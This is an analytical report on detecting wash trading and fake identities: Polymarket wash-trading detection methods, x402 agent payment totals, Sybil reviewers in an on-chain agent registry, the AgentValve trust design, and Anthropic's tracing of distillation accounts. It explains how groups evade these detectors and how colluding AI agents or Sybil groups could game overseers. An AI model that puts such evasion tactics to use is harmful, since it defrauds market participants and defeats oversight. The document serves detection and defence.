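Cheap shares make wash trading even easier, because Polymarket measures volume by counting shares but reports it with a dollar sign. A trader can buy 100,000 shares at a tenth of a cent each for $100, and each sale of those shares from one account to another adds "$100,000" to the volume. One group of 200 accounts, all with names starting with "MAY", traded 116.5 million shares and lost only $57.86 in total.

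Wash trading is illegal under American law, and it misleads people who take high volume as a sign that many traders back a price. Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the practice "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market".

### Looking for trades that cancel out

An investigator can search for sets of trades that leave everyone where they started. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, did this on IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain. Their test labels a set of trades as wash trading if, for every account involved,

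**|amount bought − amount sold| ≤ 1% of the average trade size**

Suppose A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells 100 to C, and C sells 99.5 back to A. Allowing a small margin for such differences accounts for fees and for traders who vary the amounts slightly as a disguise.

| Trade | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 100 to B | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| B sells 100 to C | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| C sells 99.5 to A | +99.5 | 0 | −99.5 |
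| Net change | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The average trade is 99.8 tokens, so the margin is about 1 token. All three accounts are within it, so the test flags the trades. If C had sold only 90 tokens back to A, A would be down 10 and C up 10, both well outside the margin. The program would then drop the last trade and test the first two, but these leave A down 100, so it would flag nothing. The test would also miss the ring of agents that paid one another $40, $38 and $35, because each agent's balance changed by at least $2 and the margin would be 38 cents.

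Testing every possible set of trades would take far too long, so Victor and Weintraud considered only groups of accounts that had traded in circles at least 100 times, and tested their trades over periods of an hour, a day and a week. They found wash trades worth $159 million and called this a lower bound. Looser settings would find more wash trades, but might also flag a short-term speculator who happened to buy back tokens from the same trader.

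The test works poorly when a scheme starts or ends with an outsider. Say A buys 100 shares from a stranger and sells them to B, B sells them to C, and C sells them to another stranger. The shares never return to A, so the trades among the three accounts leave A down 100 and C up 100. Adding the strangers' trades doesn't help, because the strangers' positions did change. Sirolly and colleagues found one such chain on Polymarket, in which 16 accounts passed 95 shares along 985 times.

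### Scoring accounts by the company they keep

Sirolly and colleagues released their own method in November 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. They assume that wash traders repeatedly close their positions, mostly by trading with other accounts that do the same. The trades don't have to form a circle.

Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its total trading that took place in markets where it closed its position at least once. An account that did 80% of its trading in such markets starts at 0.8. A position counts as closed when the account cuts its holding to 0.5% or less of the previous peak.

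Many honest traders also close their positions, so the program then takes each account's counterparties into account:

**new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of counterparties)**

The average weights each counterparty by its share of the account's trading across all markets. Suppose A and B close every position and do 98% of their trading with each other and the other 2% with users whose scores average 0.5. Both start at 1. After one round A's score is ½ × (1 + 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.995, and after several more it settles at about 0.990. A market maker, which offers to buy and sell at slightly different prices and profits from the gap, might also close every position and start at 1. But if it trades only with users whose scores average 0.5, its score drops to 0.75.

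The program repeats the update until the scores as a whole change by less than 0.001% from one round to the next, which took 12 rounds on the Polymarket data. The scores always settle because counterparties have only half the weight, so each round at least halves the largest remaining error. The sum of every account's score multiplied by its trading volume stays the same in every round. Groups that trade among themselves keep their high scores, while accounts that trade widely move towards everyone else's scores.

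The last step is to choose a threshold for each market. The program tries values between 0.8 and 0.99. At each value, it treats an account as a suspect if the account reaches the threshold and has traded in that market with another account that does. It then calculates the *spillover*:

**spillover = 1 − (volume between suspects / volume involving at least one suspect)**

If suspects trade 1 million shares with one another and 20,000 with everyone else, the spillover is 2%. The program picks the threshold with the lowest spillover. It treats all spillovers below 0.1% as equal, and if several thresholds tie, it picks the lowest. If no threshold brings the spillover down to 10%, it flags nothing in that market. Otherwise it flags every trade between accounts that both reach the chosen threshold.

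One market asked whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by between 1 and 1.5 percentage points in 2024. The method picked out five of the market's 453 accounts, with a spillover of 2.2%. Three of the five belonged to the MAY group, and two of those three had sold the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. The flagged trades made up 56.8% of the market's volume.

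### A quarter of all volume

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to every trade from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, about 29 billion shares. It flagged 24.2% of those shares. The flagged percentage of weekly volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. Of the 1.26 million accounts that had ever traded, 14% had more than half of their volume flagged.

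The method flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in politics and 3% in crypto. Fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trades. Volume here is measured in shares, so very cheap shares have a large effect. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, users traded 326.5 million shares worth $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of the volume.

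The total also depends on the threshold, though it is a substantial share of the exchange's activity at both 0.99 and 0.9. Fixed for all markets, a threshold of 0.99 would flag 18.0% of volume as wash trading, and 0.9 would flag 29.2%.

### Why another study found 1%

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, reported a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets. He counted a trade as wash trading only if an account traded with itself, or if two accounts traded with each other and then traded again with their roles reversed within 128 blocks (about four minutes). He calls the result a lower bound because his rule can't detect schemes involving more than two accounts.

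Part of the gap comes from the method, and Sirolly and colleagues' data give an idea of how much. Direct round trips, in which two accounts opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes, made up 7.5% of volume. Sirolly and colleagues also ran a version of Victor and Weintraud's test on the same trades. It caught 26.5% of the volume that the network method had flagged, while the network method caught 80.5% of the volume that the older test had flagged. These figures imply that the older test flagged about 8% of all volume.

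| Method | Trades covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network scores (Sirolly and colleagues) | All markets, November 2022 to October 2025 | 24.2% of volume |
| Trades that cancel out (Victor and Weintraud's test) | Same | About 8% of volume |
| Round trips between two accounts within three minutes | Same | 7.5% of volume |
| Direct round trips (Dubach) | 600 markets, 28 February to 27 March 2026 | 0.97% in the median market |

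Counting only quick round trips cuts the estimate to about a third, from 24.2% to 7.5%. Dubach's estimate of 0.97% is about eight times smaller still. The details of his rule may explain some of this remaining difference, but his sample and his use of a median probably matter more.

Wash traders concentrate on a few markets, so a median across markets can be low even when wash trading is a large share of total volume. In Sirolly and colleagues' data, the median market had no flagged trades, though a quarter of total volume was suspect. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports a median wash share of zero in every category of market. Dubach's median is therefore compatible with heavy wash trading in some markets, and the wash share reached 22.2% in one of his.

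His markets were also less likely to contain much wash trading, because 58% of them were crypto markets, where Sirolly and colleagues had found the least. The incentives had also changed by then. According to Qin and Yang, Polymarket introduced fees for crypto markets in January 2026, for sports in February and for other categories in March. The MAY group's trades totaled about $113 million, so a fee of even 0.1% would have increased its loss from $58 to more than $100,000.

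Fan and colleagues later applied the network method, with the same settings, to the markets in their study of geopolitical events, and it flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. This suggests that the method also gives high figures outside sports. But their data include the peak of late 2024, so they don't show how much wash trading remained in March 2026. Measuring that would require running the network method on Dubach's four weeks.

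### Checking the method without confirmed cases

Nobody has a list of proven wash traders on Polymarket, so we can't calculate the method's precision or recall directly. Sirolly and colleagues stress that their figures are estimates and also looked for other evidence.

The most convincing evidence comes from transfers of money outside the exchange. A network of 1,028 accounts was traced back to a single account, "fengchu", which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The network traded 792 million shares and lost $511 overall. The detection method flagged 99.9% of the network's trades without using funding records. Trading patterns can show that accounts form a group, but funding records are much better evidence that the group has one owner.

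The researchers also identified other groups from similar names and trading habits. In the largest, with 109,142 accounts, the network method flagged 93.3% of internal trading, while Victor and Weintraud's test flagged almost none. In a group of 890 accounts that traded in threes, the older test flagged 72.2% and the network method 8.7%. Some accounts in that group never closed their positions, which lowered the whole group's scores.

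The method uses neither speed nor price, so both offer a further check. Among accounts that had closed a position, 44% of those scoring at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. The price typically moved by less than a cent between opening and closing for 96% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers.

Most of these checks concern recall. They show that the method catches obvious wash traders but are less informative about how many honest traders it also flags. Sirolly and colleagues note that even a fixed threshold of 0.8 would have flagged almost nothing before June 2024. If the method wrongly flagged ordinary trading, it should have done so in earlier years too. This is a good argument, though it would be weaker if many honest trading programs had arrived at about the same time.

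Market makers are the traders most likely to be wrongly flagged. They close positions all day, and a few of them handle most of the trading. Qin and Yang found that 1% of the accounts that post standing offers were responsible for 84.1% of the volume traded against such offers. The network method does not flag a market maker that serves ordinary users, as in the earlier example. But two market makers that traded mainly with each other, or with programs that exploit small price differences, could score as high as wash traders. Payments for providing liquidity can also produce volume that looks suspicious to outsiders. In September 2026, the rival exchange Kalshi denied rumours of wash trading in its perpetuals (futures contracts with no expiry date) and pointed to its liquidity incentives (Kalshi, 2026).

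*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a simpler filter, excluding purchases by accounts that do most of their trading with very few others. This removed 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money spent. Many of those accounts may be harmless, since someone who has traded only once may well have had only one counterparty.

Researchers also disagree about Polymarket's largest market, on the 2024 presidential election. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, estimated that about a third of its volume was wash trading, Fortune (2024) reported. The firm compared each account's purchases with its sales and its holdings with its volume. The network method flagged nothing in the contracts on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, because no threshold brought the spillover down to 10%. Those contracts may still have had wash trading, since the method returns zero whenever it can't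 separate a group cleanly from the rest of the market. This is most likely in a big market where suspects and honest users trade with one another.

According to TokenPost, Rutgers University statistician Harry Crane argues that claims of manipulation on Polymarket are exaggerated or politically driven. Political motives would be an odd explanation for the Columbia findings, since the method found the most wash trading in sports markets and none in the main presidential contracts. Exaggeration is harder to rule out because nobody can measure how often the method flags legitimate trades.

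### Mixing in outside trades

Some wash traders have already tried to look more normal. A group of 514 accounts, with names such as "Mazric" and "Therzia", occasionally traded with accounts outside the group, left a few shares unsold and sometimes held large opposite bets until the event. Individual accounts gained or lost about $17,000 on average, while the whole group gained only $1,347. The older test flagged just 5.7% of the group's internal trading, but the network method flagged 94.4%. The outside trades hardly affected the network method's score, which depends on volume, because the accounts did 99.8% of their trading with one another.

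A group could hide better by trading more with outsiders. Suppose its members trade 900,000 shares with each other and 150,000 with outsiders whose scores average 0.5. Each internal trade counts towards two members' volume, so outsiders account for 150,000 of the members' combined 1.95 million, or 7.7%. If the members close every position and trade this way in all markets, their scores settle at about 0.96, which is still very high. But the spillover is 150,000/1,050,000, or 14%, so the method would flag none of their trades unless another threshold gave a cleaner split. An overseer could use a fixed threshold or accept more spillover, at the risk of flagging more honest trades.

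Outside trades also cost money. Dubach found that for contracts priced near 50 cents, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was typically about 4% of the price. Buying a share and selling it back would therefore cost about 2 cents, and the price might move in the meantime. The gap can be much smaller for near-certain outcomes. In one ice hockey market, 3,866 accounts bought shares from 12 apparently honest market makers at 99.6 cents and sold them back at 99.5. The network method generally doesn't flag such trades, because the accounts don't need to trade with one another.

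A group can also evade the method by not closing its positions. The account "monasa" sold 12,000 shares to three other accounts and then bought them back. It did this 280 times with different partners, always keeping at least 3,000 shares, and the method flagged none of its group's trading. Sirolly and colleagues acknowledge that wash traders would adapt if an exchange used their method. They add that the drop in mid-2025 may reflect new tactics, though Polymarket may also have cracked down. They suggest other starting scores, such as one based on how little money an account ties up for each share it trades.

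### Closed groups of agents

The network method could run on any marketplace that records who trades with whom, but it is unlikely to work as well on AI agents. Traders on an exchange like Polymarket don't normally choose their counterparties, so two accounts that repeatedly trade with each other are suspicious. An agent that buys data or computing power does choose, and an honest one may return to the same reliable supplier hundreds of times.

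An overseer would need a starting score that distinguishes loyal customers from wash traders. A customer's money mostly stays with the supplier, while money in a wash-trading group keeps returning to the agents that spent it. The score could therefore measure what share of an agent's payments returns to it, directly or through other agents, within about a day. Two honest agents that regularly buy from each other would still score high, so the overseer would also have to check what they delivered.

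Sirolly and colleagues also propose account age as a clue, but it would be less useful. Wash traders on Polymarket often created accounts in quick succession. For example, more than 1,800 of monasa's partners appeared within 18 minutes. But a company that starts 1,000 agents for a legitimate job will create their accounts just as quickly.

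## Agent payments and agent reviews on public blockchains

Software agents already buy services and rate one another on public blockchains, where anyone can read the records. Gong expects agents to trade there before they trade through banks, because a program can open a blockchain wallet without passing a bank's customer checks. The blockchain records are the most direct evidence about agents in actual use. They are hard to interpret, though, because they show what an address did but not whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person controlled it.

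### Paying within a web request

The most widely used payment system for agents is x402, which Cloudflare developed with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. It is named after 402, a web status code reserved in 1997 for pages that charge a fee. According to Visa, the code went unused because fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic.

A program can buy something through x402 without a person approving the purchase. It first asks a server for, say, a weather forecast, and the server responds with code 402 and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed permission to move that sum out of its wallet, almost always in the stablecoin USDC. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers the forecast.

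In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) measured this traffic for the blockchain analytics firm TRM. Known facilitators had settled about $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions since May 2025, an average of 26 cents each. Hodge then removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million, or 49% of the total.

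These screens resemble the filters for wash trading. The ten-buyer minimum can pass an owner with ten wallets and exclude a genuine new seller with nine customers. Most sellers are small. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that 98% of the sellers who took a payment in July on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, received fewer than ten payments that month.

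Hodge next estimated how much of the remaining $25.62 million came from agents. Under a permissive test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required several months of activity, plus either a listing in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the money (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict one.

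The true share could lie outside this range. Both tests leave out an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents may do this. Both would also count a script that buys data at varying prices as an agent.

### Why the totals differ so much

Two other analytics firms have published totals for x402. Artemis, in research that Visa commissioned, counted $15.0 million up to April 2026. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion for August 2026 alone.

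| Firm | Payments counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | Those settled by known facilitators on three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million, or $25.6 million after screening |
| Artemis | x402 payments, without suspected wash trades and tests | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Every USDC payment made by signed permission on five blockchains | August 2026 | $2.59 billion, or $317 million without one contract |

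Bitquery's total of $2.59 billion is so high because signed permissions are older than x402 and other businesses also use them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that x402 adds no distinguishing mark, so its payments look like any other signed USDC transfer on a blockchain. A single contract that moves money between blockchains accounts for 88% of Bitquery's total. The remaining $317 million is still six times what TRM counted in sixteen months, but it includes $87 million from a trading venue and another $87 million on Ethereum, where the median payment was $72. Bitquery concludes that almost none of the total came from AI agents.

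All three firms make money by analysing such data, so they benefit if readers believe that raw totals need expert filtering. The raw totals here clearly do need it, but outsiders can't check Artemis's filter. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis keeps the rules secret so that projects can't design their traffic to pass. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the filter classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed".

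In late January 2026, Artemis's filter classified about 2.2 million payments on the Polygon blockchain as real. Four Pillars examined 2.1 million Polygon payments from that period and found that 30 new wallets had made 91.8% of them. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address, which collects charges for a data platform called AISA. The wallets all started paying on 18 January and almost stopped on 1 February. One party probably ran all 30, but Four Pillars could not tell whether it was buying data on a large scale or inflating Polygon's figures. Bitquery found that the same address received another 5.7 million one-cent payments in August.

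On Base, Bitquery found a wallet that had paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second. This pair and the one-cent payments on Polygon accounted for 83% of the agent-sized payments Bitquery counted. The receiving address on Base had sent only six transactions, which is some evidence of real purchases, because a wash trader's money normally comes back, as in the closed groups on Polymarket. Still, one owner could control both wallets and leave the money, roughly $90,000, in the receiving one.

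### Payments that can't be matched to an agent

Even when an investigator knows that a payment went through x402, they may not be able to tell which agent received it. Several agents can share one payment wallet. Others work through the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace where buyers pay into a shared account that holds the money until the work is finished and then pays the seller.

Xiong and colleagues explain that payments through the shared account can't be reliably traced because the buyer's deposit carries no job number and the seller is paid at an address other than the wallet it lists in the agent registry. The account has much the same effect as a mixer, although its purpose is to protect buyers. Only payments that go directly to a wallet listed by a single agent can be matched reliably.

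The marketplace keeps a public record of each job, including its buyer, seller and budget. An investigator who knows the seller's payout address can follow the money from there, but that address is not linked to the identity under which other agents know the seller.

### A public registry with almost no rules

That registry follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. Anyone can post a score for an agent, with labels for what the score measures and an optional file of evidence. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of these checks.

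The one rule the software enforces against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this by using another wallet.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
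| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents are placeholders. The same stock description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 of them, nearly all on BSC. Someone could have posted all 122,798 reviews on Base for about $330.

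One review can also be enough to ruin an agent's average, because the software accepts scores of almost any size. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, then a single new review moves the average to a target τ if its score is

**(n + 1)τ − nm**

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average score of 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero by posting a single score of about −155,000, and the software allows scores as low as −10³⁸.

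The standard's designers warn that fake reviewers can distort the plain average, and they don't offer it as a measure of trust. They expect each application to choose which reviewers to count, which requires knowing which reviewers are independent.

### Grouping reviewers by first funder

Posting a review costs a fee, so a new wallet can't post one until it holds some of the blockchain's own currency. The address that first sends it some is its *first funder*. Someone who sets up 50 wallets to write reviews has to fund all of them, which is easiest to do from one address.

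Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to its first funder and grouped reviewers with the same funder. If the funder was also a reviewer, they traced that reviewer's funder too. For example, if A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group, with A at its root. They also applied the rule across blockchains, so an address that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base connects the two reviewers.

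On Base the method flagged 90.6% of reviewers. The share was lower on Ethereum, at 73.6%, and lowest on BSC, at 59.2%. The researchers then deleted every review by a flagged reviewer to see what remained. On Ethereum, 15.5% of the rated agents had no valid review left, compared with 72.3% on BSC and 89.4% on Base. (A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures of 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%.)

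Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews had raised the typical score by 7 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 10.3 points on BSC and 9 points on Base. Sybil reviewers might be attacking competitors, but some may just be automated rating services, since many labels on Base concern risk. A service that posts from 20 wallets should still count as one opinion, even if its ratings are honest.

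### What a shared funder proves

Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet. The exchange is the first funder of all those wallets, so a rule that groups wallets by first funder puts its customers in one group. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, but exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary addresses, and the paper reports no step that removes exchanges.

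Platforms that bring in new users raise the same problem. In their analysis of registrations, Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to a platform called Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. They rightly conclude that such a platform need not operate the agents it registers. But if the platform also sent each user a little currency for fees, the users who wrote reviews would all end up in one group.

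A funder doesn't have to be very large to cause false alarms. Suppose all 3,073 reviewers on Base were independent, and some exchange was the first funder of one new wallet in 1,000. The chance that a reviewer funded by this exchange shares it with at least one other reviewer is

**1 − 0.999³⁰⁷² ≈ 95%**

The same chance is only about 7% among BSC's 76 reviewers. The rule will flag more honest reviewers as the number of reviewers grows. The actual flag rates are lowest on BSC, which has the fewest reviewers, and highest on Base, which has the most. Three blockchains are too few to prove anything, but false alarms would produce this pattern.

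How much this matters depends on the false-alarm rate. If the rule flags every Sybil reviewer and a share a of the honest ones, and f is the share of all reviewers flagged, then the true share of Sybil reviewers is

**(f − a) / (1 − a)**

On Base, the rule flags a share f = 90.6% of reviewers. If it never flags an honest reviewer, 90.6% of reviewers are Sybils. The Sybil share falls to 81% if the rule flags half of the honest reviewers, 53% if it flags 80% of them, and 6% if it flags 90%.

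Nobody has measured a. Xiong and colleagues report no comparison of their flags with confirmed cases. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns when explaining the method, but the abstract says that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", which a shared funder alone doesn't establish. It would be fairly easy to estimate a by applying the same rule to 3,073 randomly chosen wallets on Base that have never reviewed an agent. If most of those wallets also shared a first funder, the 90.6% would be weak evidence of coordination.

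Reviews with proof of payment give another reason for doubt. The rule flagged 92.6% of the 770 such reviews on Base, the same percentage as for reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that proofs of payment are worthless, because a reviewer can write anything in that field. But they also found that 669 of the proofs on Base match a real payment, so at least 612 of the flagged reviews refer to a payment that took place. Some reviewers may have copied someone else's payment reference or paid an agent of their own. Others may be real customers whose wallets came from the same platform.

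### Stronger evidence from behaviour

The best evidence of manipulation is how some of the groups behaved. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder posted 90 reviews of just three agents, and 89% of their scores were 100. According to the paper, 70% of these reviews repeated an earlier pairing of reviewer and agent. The other 27 cover every possible pairing, so each reviewer rated all three agents, which independent customers would be very unlikely to do by chance.

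On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the blockchain's total. Most of the reviews an agent would read there therefore came from one group, whatever the true number of Sybil reviewers. The group posted 6,295 of its reviews within 24 hours, and 73% of its scores were exactly 70.

The clearest case is on Base, where one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. Of these wallets, 79 never made another transaction, and 56 had the same number of earlier transactions. Their money came through a smart contract, which the first-funder rule ignores, so the rule could not have linked them directly. Xiong and colleagues linked them by identifying who had triggered the contract.

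These three cases involve 109 of about 3,800 reviewers. The researchers report similar repetition in the largest groups generally, but don't say how many flagged reviewers behaved this way. An overseer could reasonably treat a shared funder as a reason to examine a group's behaviour, and act only if that behaviour is also suspicious. Sirolly and colleagues had stronger evidence on Polymarket, where their method identified a group from its trades alone and the funding records then confirmed it.

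The reviews are poor evidence of quality even if most of the reviewers are honest. On Base, 41% of the agents with reviews had no link to a description file, so it is unclear what the reviewers were rating. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone by the kind of signed transfer that x402 uses. The others, who wrote 94.9% of the reviews, could have paid another way, paid from another wallet, or used a free service, but these explanations probably don't account for most of their reviews.

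### Where first-funder tracing works less well

Bitquery used the same kind of tracing to learn who delivers x402 payments on Base. Twenty wallets relayed nine out of ten payments, and one wallet had funded all twenty in nearly identical instalments. Bitquery concluded that the wallets are a single system, although it couldn't identify the owner. Spreading this work over several wallets is not improper.

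The investigation also found that scammers had sent the relay wallets counterfeit stablecoins from addresses made to resemble real ones, so almost every apparent funder was fake. An investigator has to confirm that the tokens are genuine and compare addresses in full. Xiong and colleagues avoid counterfeit tokens by tracing only the blockchain's own currency.

That choice can complicate tracing buyers. Because the facilitator pays the network fee, an agent can make x402 payments from a wallet that has never held any of the blockchain's own currency, so the wallet has no first funder in the usual sense. An overseer would have to find out who first sent it USDC instead. This should work much the same way, but nobody has reported testing it on agents.

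### Limiting what fake identities can do

An open marketplace with no company to check identities might do better to limit the damage Sybil accounts can cause than to try to find them all. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a way to do this for payments. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to particular other agents, and a payment can go ahead only if enough of this capacity connects the buyer to the seller. The system ignores overall ratings.

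Suppose agent E wants to pay agent C $5. E has never dealt with C, but E extends at least $5 of capacity to B, and B extends at least $5 to C. The system makes the payment and reserves $5 on both links, so that no other payment can rely on the same capacity. What happens next depends on E's verdict:

- If E is satisfied, the system releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from E to C worth $5.
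- If E is neutral or doesn't respond by the deadline, the system releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- If E complains, both links permanently lose $5 of capacity. E doesn't get its money back.

Now suppose one party controls a group of fake agents, and honest agents extend capacities of $5, $10 and $15 to members of that group. Any payment from an honest agent to a fake one has to cross one of these three links, whatever route it takes. At any given time, therefore,

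**honest agents' money at risk ≤ capacity that honest agents extend to the group**

which here is $30. The owner can add 10,000 more identities and have them extend millions of dollars of trust to one another, but the limit stays at $30, because none of that adds capacity across the boundary. As with the balance of a group of accounts, only what crosses the boundary counts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network built from real Ethereum transfers among 1,055 owners of registered agents. They treated parts of the network as hostile and attached up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The money at risk stayed at its original limit, but it rose 10,000-fold under two simpler rules that let agents receive more as their positive reviews grew in number or value. Since the limit follows mathematically from the design, the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

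A malicious buyer could attack in another way, by paying honest sellers and then complaining, in order to destroy the capacity that honest agents extend to one another. AgentValve reduces this risk by limiting the number of links in a route. A buyer only gains capacity from honest agents by paying them and reporting satisfaction. Each dollar gained this way can later destroy at most a dollar on every other link of a route. If H is the maximum number of links,

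**honest capacity destroyed ≤ (H − 1) × money paid to honest agents**

If routes are limited to six links, an attacker who has paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $50 of capacity. In artificial networks designed as a worst case, the damage reached this limit. In the Ethereum network, the damage averaged no more than 3.6 times the money paid, because some link on the route usually had too little capacity to carry more.

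### What honest newcomers pay

A new seller has no capacity, so nobody can pay it. It first has to pay a nonrefundable fee to receive an equal amount of capacity from one of a few agents that the system assumes to be honest. To accept a first order of $20, a seller has to pay $20 up front. A fraudster who then cheats a buyer out of $20 gains nothing, and can't reuse the fee for another identity as it could a returnable deposit. An honest seller can earn more capacity through satisfied customers, but it has to recover its fee from its first few sales.

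A newly registered buyer can make a first payment without paying for capacity, but only to a seller that already has enough capacity from one of the trusted agents. Somebody has to choose the trusted agents, so the system still has some central authority.

Every payment also costs more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the simplest kind costs $0.04 to $0.21 in fees on Ethereum. That would be 7 to 35 times the median payment on Base, which Bitquery puts at about $0.006. Fees on Base are much lower, roughly a twentieth of those on Ethereum if the cost of posting a review is a fair guide. Even then, the fee would range from a third of the median payment to nearly twice it.

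The biggest drawback may be that many honest payments fail. In the Ethereum network, 44% of the payments that Zhang and colleagues tried were impossible because there was too little capacity between buyer and seller. Only 41% went through when payments could be split over at most four routes of up to six links each. These results overstate how often payments would succeed across the whole network, because the test used only pairs of agents with some route between them, and just 1.8% of all pairs have one. For two owners picked at random, the chance of being able to pay would be around 1%.

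The results were much better in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, where 85% of payments went through under the same limits. All payments went through when the system allowed more routes and longer ones. A mature market might look more like this artificial network, or it might have a few popular sellers and many agents with hardly any connections.

### How a patient group could still profit

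The $30 limit applies at any given moment, but the total loss over time can be higher. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system treats silence as neutral and releases the capacity, so the group can cheat again. Ten undetected frauds of $30 would cost honest agents $300. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the deadline to the type of service, since a longer one gives buyers more time to complain but keeps capacity locked for longer.

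A group can also raise its limit by behaving well. If it does $500 worth of good work for new customers who report being satisfied, those customers extend it another $500 of capacity, and it can then cheat them out of that much. This is slower and more expensive than inventing reviewers because the group has to do real work first, but it may be worthwhile for an AI agent that can do the work cheaply.

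A malicious buyer can also tie up capacity on links by making a payment, withholding its verdict until the deadline, and repeating this. Honest buyers who need those links have to wait or find another route. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

AgentValve also does not protect against collusion between agents that have earned their capacity honestly. Two established sellers could agree to keep their prices high, and every payment to them would pass because each buyer received the service it ordered.

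## The fraudulent accounts Anthropic linked together

Anyone can trace the wallets behind agent reviews on a public blockchain. A company that sells access to an AI model has private records with more detail, such as the card used to pay for an account and the network and content of each request. In February 2026, Anthropic used such records to accuse three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how it linked the accounts.

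The accused companies allegedly wanted training data for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic considers these campaigns a breach of its terms, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. A company that wants Claude's answers anyway needs Sybil accounts, which seem to belong to other people. The case is therefore about hidden parties posing as thousands of customers, not about agents that collude. It should still carry over to AI agents fairly well, because the owner of a large group of agents also has to pay for accounts and send requests from somewhere.

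### What gave the accounts away

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

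Anthropic also compared network addresses across the campaigns, and in some cases other companies reported the same actors on their own platforms.

Only some of these signals are resource traces. A shared payment method is a trace of money, and the timing of requests is a trace of compute because it comes from the usage meter. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading one workload across them. Network addresses, metadata and partners' reports concern identity and behaviour rather than resources.

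Anthropic mentions shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, whose campaign accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. The payment methods helped to show that some accounts belonged together, but Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, addresses and infrastructure to identify the company behind each campaign. It doesn't say how many accounts each signal linked, so we can't tell how much payment records alone would have revealed.

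The content of the requests mattered too. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden change that accounts make together can link them even if they share no card or address. But honest customers also try new models, so an investigator would need to know how quickly they usually switch.

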